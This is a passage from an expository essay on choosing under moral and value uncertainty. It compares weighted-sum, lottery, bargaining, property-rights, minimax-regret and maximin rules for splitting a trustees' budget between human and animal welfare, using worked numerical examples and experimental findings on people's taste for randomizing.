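How much one bad factor lowers the total value depends on whether a score of zero destroys all of it. If a zero on any factor only halves the value, so that a score of s multiplies it by 0.5 + 0.5s, the same six scores give about 0.43. Forethought supports the harsher model with an analogy to someone whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's overall well-being might be closer to the median than to that of the best lives. This suggests that one serious flaw can do a lot of damage, but such a life still has considerable value, which fits the milder model better.

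Uncertainty about how the factors combine can itself favour balance. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that value is the average of the six scores and 0.4 that it is their product. The uneven future in Forethought's example then has a mixture utility of 0.48. A future that scores 0.75 on every factor has a slightly lower average, but its product is 0.18 and its mixture utility is 0.52.

Multiplied factors are a bad reason to divide money between hypotheses, though. If each hypothesis needs its own six factors, and the score on each factor is proportional to the money spent on it, then x units are worth at most (x/100)⁶. The 60/40 split scores 0.05 on A and 0.004 on B, for a mixture utility of 0.03.

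### Variables that must not go negative

Armstrong's division of variables into linear, necessary and disastrous ones, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, comes with a formula for values that a single failure can ruin. If any necessary variable falls to zero or below, the linear value disappears. Each disastrous variable v subtracts e^(−v) from the total, a penalty that is tiny when v is large and positive and enormous when v is very negative. The utility of an outcome is therefore

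(sum of the linear variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of the penalties).

The agent does not know which variables belong in each group. Suppose it has a list of N candidates for necessary variables and knows only that n of them are necessary. Each way of choosing n variables from the list is a value hypothesis, and the agent gives them all equal credence. If it lets one candidate go negative, the chance that it has destroyed all value is n/N, so the expected linear value falls by that fraction.

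Suppose two of ten candidates are necessary for anything to have value, and the agent does not know which two. Dropping one candidate then carries a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. Suppose also that protecting each candidate takes 5 units from a budget of 100, and that value is otherwise proportional to what remains. Protecting all ten leaves 50 units. Dropping one leaves 55 units with an 80 per cent chance of being worth anything, or 44 in expectation, so the agent should protect all ten. If protection takes more than about 7 units each, the agent should drop at least one. A rule that maximized the worst case would still protect all ten, as long as doing so left some of the budget.

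The possible loss from the disastrous variables has no such cap. If a variable has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of belonging to that group, its expected penalty is about 22 at −10 and about 485,000 at −20. An agent that maximizes the mixture will give up a great deal of linear value to prevent such a fall, because the penalty grows much faster than any linear gain.

The fraction n/N relies on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to sacrifice the necessary variables than the others. A reader's comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives a counterexample in which an opponent places a fixed number of landmines where they are most likely to hit a vehicle. A driver who treats all possible positions as equally likely will underestimate the danger on whichever route the opponent expects. The driver needs game theory to predict where the mines will be, and the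 commenter thinks the result would look much like preparing for the worst case. Armstrong's approach would include that caution in the mixture by replacing the equal credences with ones based on the opponent's likely strategy.

### Second-best for everyone, or worthless to everyone

An option that no hypothesis ranks first can still be the best choice. Field's *Recklessness and Uncertainty* defines a Jackson case as one in which an agent ought to choose an option they know is suboptimal, and would be unacceptably reckless to choose anything else. The name comes from Frank Jackson's example of a doctor and three drugs.

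MacAskill and colleagues give a version in which the doubt is about values. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and half a vial each would give both of them 49. Susan has equal credence in the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the drug is worth 49 on the first view, compared with 50 for giving it all to Anne, and 98 on the second, compared with 100 for giving it all to Charlotte. Its expected value is 73.5, compared with 50 for giving the whole vial to either patient, and it is the best option for any credence in the second view between about 2 and 96 per cent. My Favorite Theory could never recommend splitting, because there is a better option on each view.

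Splitting the vial works because half a dose does nearly as much for Anne as a full one. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case in which splitting fails but another compromise succeeds. A mine is flooding, with ten giraffes in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Leaving both open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts washes debris into both and kills all the animals. The decision-maker gives equal credence to two views about the animals' value. On the first, which Kaczmarek and colleagues attribute to Peter Singer, all the animals count equally. On the second, Shelly Kagan's, status varies between species, and they suppose that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

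| Option | All count equally | Canaries count a quarter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Leave both open | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues give leaving both shafts open scores of 16 and 8, but the survivors they describe add up to 18 and 9. The difference matters because, with their scores, blocking shaft B would beat leaving both open by 12.5 to 12.

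Leaving both shafts open and partly blocking both are each a middle course that neither view ranks first. Leaving both open achieves 90 per cent of the best possible score on each view, while partly blocking both achieves nothing on either. Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence leads to partly blocking both shafts, and never to leaving them open, because neither view would leave its share of the bricks unused.

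Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman deny that doubt about values can make a safe second-best option the right choice. They argue that people's moral beliefs, unlike their factual ones, do not affect how we should judge their actions. Weatherson's example is Martha, who has studied the arguments about eating meat, concluded correctly that it is permissible, and still has some doubts. He thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering steak, although she knows that tofu would be morally safe. Field replies that this intuition depends on the size of her doubt, the stakes and the quality of her evidence, and that these also affect judgements about factual risks.

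That dispute matters for splitting the vial and leaving both shafts open, because the true theory ranks some other option above each of them. Neither side defends partly blocking both shafts, because it is the worst option whichever theory is true.

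## Randomizing between extremes or fixing a compromise

When a compromise achieves nothing, as dividing the bricks did in the flooding mine, the trustees could let chance decide. They could put 100 tickets in a box, 60 for people and 40 for animals, and give the whole budget to the cause on the ticket they draw. Like the proportional allocation, this lottery reflects their credences, but the result is always a corner allocation. The table gives the expected mixture utility of the lottery, the proportional allocation and backing A.

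| Value of x units | Everything to A | Fixed 60/40 split | Lottery with 60/40 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x/100 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Concave: √(x/100) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Convex: (x/100)² | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The lottery scores the same in every row because it always ends at one of the two corners, where the three curves agree. The trustees draw A with probability 0.6 and score 0.6, or draw B with probability 0.4 and score 0.4, for an average of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

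### Why the lottery never comes first

The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its possible results, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore never strictly prefers a lottery to the best of its prizes, and is indifferent only when the prizes tie. If the trustees had credence 0.5 in each hypothesis and both hypotheses were linear, backing either cause, drawing a ticket to choose between them, and dividing the money in any way would all have an expected utility of 0.5.

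Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) add in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that a strict preference for randomizing violates betweenness, a weaker condition than independence. Betweenness requires a lottery between two options to rank somewhere between them. Defending a strict preference for lotteries therefore means rejecting betweenness as well as independence.

If the likelier hypothesis has credence p, a lottery weighted by credence has an expected score of p² + (1 − p)², which is (1 − p)(2p − 1) less than backing the favourite. The loss is zero at p = 0.5, rises to 0.08 at 0.6 and peaks at 0.125 at 0.75. It is only about 0.01 at 0.99, because the trustees would then hardly ever draw the other ticket.

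By Jensen's inequality, a concave function's value at the average of several amounts is at least the average of its values at those amounts. For a convex function, the inequality is reversed. The lottery gives people 60 units on average, but always as 100 or nothing. With square roots, the split scores 0.77 on A and 0.63 on B, while the lottery averages 0.60 and 0.40. With squares, the split scores 0.36 and 0.16, and the lottery's averages are unchanged.

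So the split is better than the lottery under both hypotheses if both utilities are concave, and worse under both if they are convex. Changing the credences, or the exchange rate between a unit of A and a unit of B, can't reverse either result. Trustees who have no idea how to compare the two scales can therefore still reject the lottery if they are sure that both causes have diminishing returns. They can't rule out backing A in the same way, because backing A is better than the split under A and worse under B.

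If we plot expected scores, a lottery between the corners of the Pareto frontier can reach any point on the straight line between them. This improves on the available compromises where the frontier curves inward, but adds nothing where it bulges outward. If the frontier is flat, the middle outcomes are already, as Armstrong puts it, "mixes between extremes".

### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi is the best-known argument for choosing by lot. Epstein and Segal (1992) describe his 1967 example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible unit of a good to give to either Carla or Dan, who have identical claims to it. Whoever gets the good has utility 1 and the other has 0. The utilities add up to 1 whether the government gives the good to Carla or tosses a coin for it, so the two policies are equally good on Harsanyi's formula. Diamond thought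 the toss was better because it gives Dan a "fair shake".

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare this with a story by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one present to give and two children. She could give it to either child but prefers to draw lots. Expected utility theory cannot account for her preference, which Machina considers rational.

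Harsanyi first replied by appealing again to standards of rationality. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the example tests whether the expected utility axioms are standards of rationality. The philosopher John Broome developed a more accommodating reply, which is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Dan goes without after a fair toss" may be a better outcome than "Dan goes without because nobody considered him", in which case preferring the toss satisfies the axioms. But the trustees cannot use this reply, because if only human welfare counts, or only animal welfare does, the fairness of their procedure has no value in itself.

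The preference for a toss also seems to lead to an endless series of tosses, because once Carla has won, another toss would again seem fairer than handing her the good. Epstein and Segal respond that Dan has already had his chance, and that a government should take this into account. Suppose it wants to maximize the product of Carla's and Dan's expected utilities. It has one medical treatment, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to each person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss for the treatment and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

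Suppose Carla wins the treatment. Following the plan now gives Carla a utility of 12 and Dan 2, with a product of 24, while giving all the money to Dan gives them 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A government that recalculated now would break its promise. If it still averages in the other possible outcome, in which Carla had 2 and Dan 12, the product is 7 × 7 = 49 for following the plan and 6 × 7.5 = 45 for breaking it. Like Garrabrant's married couple, the government then lets its decision depend on something that can no longer happen. Epstein and Segal think that respect for the process justifies this in social decisions.

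Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Hardly anyone would think it an improvement to reshuffle everybody's genes at random by genetic engineering. Epstein and Segal agree because, they argue, nature has already held the lottery. Under their axiom, randomizing is better only when the options are equally good overall, and they may no longer be equally good once one person has had a better chance than another.

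### Fairness between hypotheses

That restriction matters for the trustees because, at credences of 0.6 and 0.4 on a common scale, they do not regard funding people and funding animals as equally good. Epstein and Segal's axiom therefore gives them no reason to draw lots. A point similar to Harsanyi's about nature also applies here. Armstrong's defence of backing the favourite assumed that, before the evidence came in, each hypothesis was equally likely to end up ahead. If that is true, the evidence was already a fair draw, and drawing lots again only lowers the expected score.

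The argument for a lottery is stronger when different people hold the competing hypotheses, because people can complain of unfair treatment. Suppose six of ten trustees are convinced that only people matter and the other four that only animals do. If the majority always decides, the four never get their way. A lottery with 60/40 odds gives every trustee equal influence.

Drawing lots can also guard against prejudice. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else could "guard against partiality and oppression". Trustees who suspect that their upbringing has inflated their credence in A might want a procedure that leaves less room for that bias. But if they can divide the money, an even split limits the bias as well as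 an even draw.

A lottery is most useful when resources can't be split between the causes. If the foundation owns one building that can become either a clinic or an animal hospital, or if each cause needs 70 of the 100 units, a draw is the only way to give both hypotheses a chance of being acted on. The lottery still has a lower expected score, 0.52 against 0.60 for choosing the clinic outright.

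If the good is divisible, people who care about equality must also choose between equal chances and equal results. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which one policy leaves two people with utilities of 3 and 1 for certain, while under another a coin toss decides who gets 4 and who gets 0. The toss gives them equal prospects, with an expected utility of 2 each, but either result is more unequal than 3 and 1. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico favor the first policy, and recommend that policymakers attend to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

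One rule that Mongin and Pivato discuss, by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, accounts for both kinds of equality. It uses several sets of weights, each covering every person under each result of the coin toss, and scores a policy by its lowest weighted average utility across those sets. With the four sets in Mongin and Pivato's illustration, giving each person half the utility scores 0.5, Diamond's coin toss scores 0.4, and giving everything to one person scores 0.3. Someone who accepts this rule can agree with Diamond about the toss and still prefer a fixed compromise where one exists.

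### One draw

The main objection to the lottery is that its outcome is always extreme. One cause gets 100 units and the other gets none, and if animals are what matters, there is a 60 per cent chance that they get nothing. Picking one of Bostrom's definitions of "duck-like" at random has the same defect.

Repeating the draw would help, as the next table shows. The trustees split the budget into equal parts and draw a separate ticket for each, always with 60/40 odds.

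| Number of draws | Units per draw | Expected mixture utility, square roots | Expected mixture utility, squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

With 100 draws, people usually get between 50 and 70 units, and the lottery is practically the same as the proportional allocation. So the trustees might as well split the money when they can repeat the draw. With a single building or a decision that shapes the whole future, they get only one result, and the averages don't protect them against it.

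The trustees also have to honour the draw. If it selects animals, they must give animals the whole budget for a mixture utility of 0.4, although ignoring the result and funding people would give 0.6. An expected-utility maximizer would ignore the result every time this happened, so the lottery would in effect become the policy of backing A. To keep to the lottery, the trustees need a binding commitment or a concern for the procedure like the one Epstein and Segal defend.

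Demski gives a reason for randomizing that has nothing to do with fairness: mixed strategies tend to be very useful against an adversary.

### Do people want to randomize?

People who face the same choice several times often answer differently, perhaps because their tastes fluctuate or because they make mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people do it on purpose.

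Eighty undergraduates in Los Angeles chose between pairs of gambles on a four-sided die. In one of the harder questions, the first gamble paid 90 tokens on two of the faces and 10 on the others, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. The first part of the experiment repeated each of ten questions several times, far apart and without warning. A later part asked seven of the questions three times in a row, and the instructions announced the repetition. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round from these two parts, so nobody could reduce their risk by adding up payoffs across rounds. Choosing one gamble twice and the other once amounted to a lottery between them with odds of two to one.

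In the first part, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. In the later part 71 per cent still did, almost always on hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better. They do not seem to have been reconsidering the questions. On the hard ones, the median first answer took seven seconds, and the second and third took two seconds each, about long enough to move the mouse. Of the 52 students who varied their answers and whose explanations two independent coders classified in the same way, 41 said they had done it deliberately. Most of those 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. Only one of the 52 said they were indifferent.

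In one version of each question in the first part, the students could also pay a token, worth five cents, to have a computer toss a coin between the gambles. Of the 80 students, 29 per cent did so at least once. This is harder to reconcile with expected utility than changing one's answer, because someone who is indifferent between two gambles can toss a coin for free but should not pay to do it.

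Agranov and Ortoleva then ran three shorter experiments, each with one question that they asked three times in a row.

| Choice | Participants | Share who varied their answers |
|---|---|---|
| The hard gamble above, at ten times the stakes | 26 | 50% |
| $12 today and $10 in two weeks, or $3 today and $22 in two weeks | 47 | 34% |
| $13 for each of three people, or $17 for oneself, $27 for another and $1 for a third | 57 | 42% |

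The last question is closest to the trustees' problem, since it involves a choice between equality and a larger total, and people may well be unsure how much each matters. But the samples are small, and the design cannot exclude every alternative explanation. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, for example, that people's tastes might shift even between consecutive questions they know are identical.

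Later studies found the same tendency with other methods. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck let people choose the exact odds of a mixture, then made them confirm their choices. Of these people, 95 per cent randomized at least once, and about 45 per cent of all choices were mixtures. Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found that 53 per cent of participants handed a decision to a free coin toss. They also studied a German clearing house for university admissions, which asks applicants for several rankings of universities and uses only one, chosen at random. There, 14 per cent of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings, although they had no strategic reason to. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original result with repeated pairs of gambles. They found that difficulty and mental effort did not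 explain it, and that people randomized when conspicuous features of the gambles, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favoured different gambles.

Some of the evidence concerns generosity. Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher offered people a choice between €7.50 for themselves, €5 each for themselves and another person, and a coin toss to decide between those options. About a third chose the toss, compared with 6 per cent when the options were money and a mug, both for themselves. In a field experiment by Xing Zhang and Songfa Zhong, potential donors gave 20 per cent more if they could toss a coin to decide which of two charities received the money. If donors would otherwise have spent the extra money on other things, offering the toss could be worthwhile even for trustees who see no value in randomizing, since it would bring in funds.

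These results show that many people do not maximize expected utility over such choices, but not that those people are right. One explanation is that their preferences are complete but depart from expected utility, so that a mixture of two gambles seems better to them than either. Another is that they cannot compare the options and leave the decision to chance. Trustees who have no firm exchange rate between human and animal welfare may also be unable to compare their options, though they could respond by splitting the money instead.

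The taste for randomizing may also depend on whether people see the stakes as gains or losses. Agranov and Ortoleva report early results in which people who liked to randomize over gains disliked it for losses. If that holds up, trustees' desire for a draw could depend on whether they think of the 100 units as help that one cause will receive or as help that the other will lose.

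## Rules that split the budget even when hypotheses are linear

Trustees with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 may feel that they should divide the money 60/40, whatever the shapes of the utility functions. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* builds a theory around this intuition. In Lloyd's example, an investment banker plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a moral theory that ranks global health charities far above any others, and 0.4 in one that ranks charities fighting climate change far above any others. The theories agree on everything else. Lloyd thinks she should give 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to the climate, and calls this response Proportionality.

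If both theories are linear, maximizing expected value gives the whole budget to health instead of splitting it. Suppose each theory holds that a dollar for its favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar for the other. If h per cent of the money goes to health, the donations are worth 100 + 4h on the health theory and 500 − 4h on the climate theory. The mixture utility is 260 + 0.8h, which is 340 if health gets everything and 308 for the proportional split.

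The intuition could be a bias. Lloyd notes that people often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds are available, so an investor offered four bond funds and one stock fund may put four-fifths in bonds. Lloyd agrees that this is a poor response to doubt about facts, but finds that the intuition about moral doubt survives reflection much better. Surviving reflection is weak evidence on its own, and proportionality would be more convincing if it followed from a rule that people had other reasons to accept.

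### Bargaining between hypotheses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, take such a rule from the economics of negotiation. They imagine that each hypothesis has a representative who bargains on its behalf. The outcome if the representatives fail to agree is the disagreement point. If it scores r on A and s on B, the trustees should choose the option that maximizes

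(a − r)^0.6 × (b − s)^0.4,

which multiplies the two gains after raising each to the power of its credence. This is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. If disagreement would score 0 on both hypotheses and both are linear, the best split is 60/40, by the same calculation as for logarithmic hypotheses.

The Nash rule departs from proportional shares when a hybrid good is available. If a vaccination project scores 0.7 on both hypotheses, the Nash rule and the weighted sum both give it the whole budget for credences in A between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.9, the weighted sum gives everything to people, while the Nash rule gives a third of the budget to vaccination.

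The disagreement point matters a great deal, but nothing in the trustees' situation determines it, because hypotheses don't negotiate and there is no fact about what would happen if talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using the worst available score on each hypothesis, the outcome of doing nothing, or a lottery in which each representative's chance of choosing equals the credence in its hypothesis. With two linear hypotheses, the worst scores and the lottery both give a 60/40 split.

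The rules give different splits when the hypotheses have different shapes. In an example from Lloyd, the health theory has the square-root form and the climate theory is linear. The lottery has an expected score of 0.6 on the health theory, the same as 36 units for certain, so the health representative would accept any offer above 36 units. The Nash rule gives health about 50. Lloyd writes that using the worst scores also gives half, but the formula gives 43. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's aversion to risk should affect its share. One possible reason is that the last units add little value under a square-root hypothesis, which is why the weighted sum gives health only 56 units, instead of the 100 it would get if its theory were linear.

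A bad enough disagreement point can bring fanaticism back. Suppose both hypotheses are linear, A has a credence of 0.99, and disagreement would score 0 on B but −v on A. The Nash rule then gives people 99 − v units. If v is 50, animals get more than half the budget, and if v is 99 they get all of it, because the representative for people would lose so much without a deal.

### Owning a share and trading it

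In Lloyd's own theory, each representative owns a share of the resources equal to its credence and can spend or trade it. The banker's two representatives cannot gain by trading with each other, so each spends its own share and the result is 60/40. The disagreement point follows from who owns what, so it is no longer arbitrary.

Trade can affect the split when there are several kinds of resource. Lloyd describes a woman choosing both a career and a use for her savings. If her research time matters most under the climate theory and her donations matter most under the health theory, the climate representative can trade its share of her money for more of her working hours. She then does more research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest, and all her donations go to health.

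Suppose again that the trustees' 100 units consist of 50 units of money and 50 of land. For people, a unit of money is three times as useful as a unit of land, and for animals the reverse is true. The representative for people starts with 30 units of each, and the representative for animals starts with 20 of each. Both can gain if the representative for people trades land for money, but the final division depends on the terms of the trade.

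| Settlement | Money and land for people | Money and land for animals | Score on A | Score on B | Mixture utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 30 and 30 | 20 and 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Swap of 20 units, one for one | 50 and 10 | 0 and 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Position Maximin | 50 and 7 | 0 and 43 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Nash product of the gains | 50 and 0 | 0 and 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

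Lloyd tentatively uses Position Maximin, which considers only efficient deals that leave nobody worse off than no trade. For each deal, it finds the fraction of those deals that each representative likes no better than it, and it picks the deal whose lower fraction is highest. This needs only rankings, so it also works for theories that don't maximize the expected value of anything. However, it requires counting deals, and the count depends on how one measures the resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who include Lloyd, call their version Moral Marketplace Theory. They multiply the gains from trade without weighting them by credence, since the credences have already determined who owns what.

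Ownership and trade also handle Jackson cases, where simply spending part of the resources on the best option under each hypothesis can be disastrous. In the flooding mine, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative half the tickets in a draw for the right to decide. Without a deal, the draw has an expected score of 15 if all animals count equally and 7.5 if canaries count a quarter. Leaving both shafts open scores higher on both views, so the representatives agree to it before the draw.

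Sometimes moral theories have no room to bargain. Suppose pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save two strangers, and an agent has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. Under one version of the bargaining approach, the agent draws lots, with a 10 per cent chance of having to push him. Under another, the agent takes whichever act the draw would most probably select. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't choose between these versions, and report that one of them finds randomizing plausible here while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

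Representatives who are certain of their own theories also have odd attitudes to learning. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines a philanthropist with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 who expects that more study would lead to 0.5 and 0.5. One representative would be wholly against studying and the other wholly for it. A consistent reasoner would not expect their credences to move in a known direction, but the puzzle remains. Lloyd replies by imagining an oracle that can reveal the true theory. Each representative is sure that the oracle will confirm its own theory, so if the oracle costs c units, each expects to end up with 100 − c units, compared with 60 or 40 without it. Only because of this certainty, both agree to pay up to 40 units, which is also the limit for trustees who maximize expected value.

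### Worldview diversification

Some large donors already divide money in roughly this way. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has advocated worldview diversification, which means "putting significant resources behind each worldview" one finds plausible. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, this approach guided how Open Philanthropy would spend the billions of dollars that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had pledged to give away, though the rationale given for it was somewhat imprecise.

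Plant presents bargaining as the missing justification for splitting a budget because of doubt between moral theories. Diminishing returns can lead a donor to fund several causes, but they can do so even when the donor is certain of one theory. In Plant's example, a donor has a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism, on which preventing human extinction is hundreds of times more cost-effective than relieving poverty. The donor has a credence of 0.4 in a view that values making people happy but not creating happy people, and on which relieving poverty has priority. If relieving poverty is worth 1 per dollar on both views, and preventing extinction is worth 300 on the first and nothing on the second, then even at a credence of 0.01 in total utilitarianism, a dollar has an expected value of 3 when spent on preventing extinction and 1 when spent on relieving poverty. Maximizing the credence-weighted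 sum therefore puts the whole budget into preventing extinction, whereas bargaining would give it 1 per cent.

Bargaining also limits how much morality can demand. If someone has a credence of 0.1 in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their wealth, and 0.9 in views on which such giving is admirable but optional, bargaining would have them give away about 10 per cent. Maximizing expected value would have them give far more, because none of these views counts doing so as wrong.

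Lloyd's argument only partly supports philanthropic practice, because a worldview usually includes factual beliefs as well as moral ones. Two worldviews might disagree about how likely a catastrophe is as well as about how much future people matter. Lloyd thinks that dividing money in proportion to credence in a factual claim looks like a bias. A foundation that accepted the argument would first have to average over the factual disagreements within each moral view, then divide its money between the moral views.

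### One decision at a time, or all together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that bargaining can give different answers depending on whether an agent combines her decisions. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has credence 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in common-sense morality. Her options have the following scores under each theory.

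| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the representatives bargain over both decisions together, they settle on letting two die and preventing extinction, which is nearly ideal on both theories. If they bargain over each decision separately, the theories rank the two options in opposite orders each time, and the Nash rule recommends tossing a coin. Two coin tosses give an expected score of 0 on both theories and a one-in-four chance of the outcome that scores −9 on both.

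The weighted sum recommends letting two die and preventing extinction either way, as long as the common scale stays fixed. If Jenny rescaled each decision to run from 0 to 1, both decisions would be ties. Trustees who set a new scale for every grant would therefore have the same problem as the bargainers.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions together, so she should, though nobody can plan a whole life at once. Lloyd instead lets the representatives make contracts about future decisions. Suppose an agent with equal credence in two theories receives 100 units now and another 100 later. The best project is available now according to one theory and later according to the other. In Lloyd's example, each representative ends up with 750 if they spend their shares separately, and 1,100 if each lets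 the other control the spending when the other's best project is available. Maximizing the weighted sum gives the same plan without any contract.

Contracts become harder to defend when the future is uncertain. In another of Lloyd's cases, 100 units of money have a 20 per cent chance of arriving later. One representative gives up its preferred project now in return for control over most of that money, and the contract assigns 75 units to the project it prefers. If the money does arrive, Lloyd thinks the agent should recalculate as though she had known all along that it would, which reduces the 75 units to 55. Lloyd argues that present choices should not depend on past ignorance. But the representative made its concession in exchange for a promise, which the agent then breaks.

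Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximizing expected value, partly because of Jenny's case. They also pointed out that, under the Nash rule, the 60/40 split is no better than a 60/40 lottery for the whole budget. They doubted that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. Lloyd is not so sure that this is a fault. In a later version of their paper, quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

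### Against moral hedging

Bargaining needs no exchange rate between hypotheses, which is an advantage if no such rate exists. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) gives a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. He suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that comparisons of value between moral theories are meaningful. "Hedging" here means letting less likely theories influence a choice through their expected value, which need not involve splitting anything. With linear hypotheses, it leads the trustees to put the whole budget into one option.

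If Nissan-Rozen is right about comparisons, the trustees can't say whether 0.6 times a unit for people is more than 0.4 times a unit for animals. Lloyd agrees that such comparisons are impossible and concludes that the trustees should use a rule that doesn't need them. Under that rule, the strength of a theory's claims doesn't affect its share of the budget. If the trustees came to believe that animal suffering matters a hundred times as much as B now implies, the expected-value rule could shift the whole budget, but Lloyd's rule would leave the split unchanged.

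The two sides disagree most directly about a case close to the standing example. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare with one that also counts animal welfare. They think it obvious that saving a human life is equally valuable on both. Lloyd replies that someone could just as well say it matters more on the human-only view, where nothing else has value. Lloyd also argues that no exchange rate works between total utilitarianism, which adds up happiness, and average utilitarianism, which averages it. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, then quadrupling a population of six billion while halving its average happiness matters 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. Making average happiness count for much more produces the opposite absurdity in other cases.

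This is good evidence that some pairs of theories have no common unit, but not that every pair lacks one. The two forms of utilitarianism seem about as likely as any pair to have one. Trustees who can compare their hypotheses have information about the stakes that proportional shares don't reflect.

### Minimax regret and maximin

Some rules split a budget without using credences. The economist Charles Manski studied a planner who must divide a population between two treatments when the evidence leaves open which is better. Suppose the old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, the new one cures between 20 and 90 per cent, and no further data will narrow this range. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result possible given the facts.

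Let δ be the fraction of patients who get the new treatment. If the new treatment is as bad as it could be, regret is 0.3δ, because those patients would have done better on the old one. If it is as good as it could be, regret is 0.4(1 − δ). The maximum regret is smallest when these two values are equal, at δ = 4/7. The planner should therefore give the new treatment to about 57 per cent of patients, which limits regret to about 0.17. A Bayesian planner with linear welfare would instead estimate the new treatment's average cure rate and give it to everybody if that rate was above 50 per cent, or to nobody if it was below.

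*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives the general formula. If treatment A's average result lies between L_A and U_A and treatment B's between L_B and U_B, and either could be better, the fraction for B is

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the split balances the error of giving people A when B is better against the opposite error. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of equal treatment may forbid such a split. The planner above would then have to give everyone the new treatment, and the maximum regret would rise from 0.17 to 0.30.

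For the trustees, spending x units on people has a regret of (100 − x)/100 if A is true and x/100 if B is true. The larger of these is smallest at 50 units, whatever the credences. Maximin, which maximises the worst possible score, also gives an even split. In Manski's problem, by contrast, maximin gives every patient the old treatment, because the worst case for every division is that the new treatment cures only 20 per cent. The trustees' worst case is that B is true if they favour people and that A is true if they favour animals.

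The next table shows how many units people get under each rule if both hypotheses are linear. In the last column, the credences are 0.6 and 0.4 but a unit is worth twice as much under B as under A.

| Rule | Credences 0.6/0.4 | Credences 0.9/0.1 | B's units worth double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining from zero, or property rights | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Lowest average squared regret | 60 | 90 | 27 |
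| Minimax regret | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Maximin | 50 | 50 | 67 |

When the stakes under B double, minimax regret moves money towards animals. Maximin moves it towards people, because animals now need fewer units to reach the same score. Under both rules, far-fetched hypotheses can also easily take up most of the budget. If the trustees listed 98 more hypotheses that each needed separate spending, minimax regret would give each of the 100 hypotheses one unit, even if the new ones were almost certainly false.

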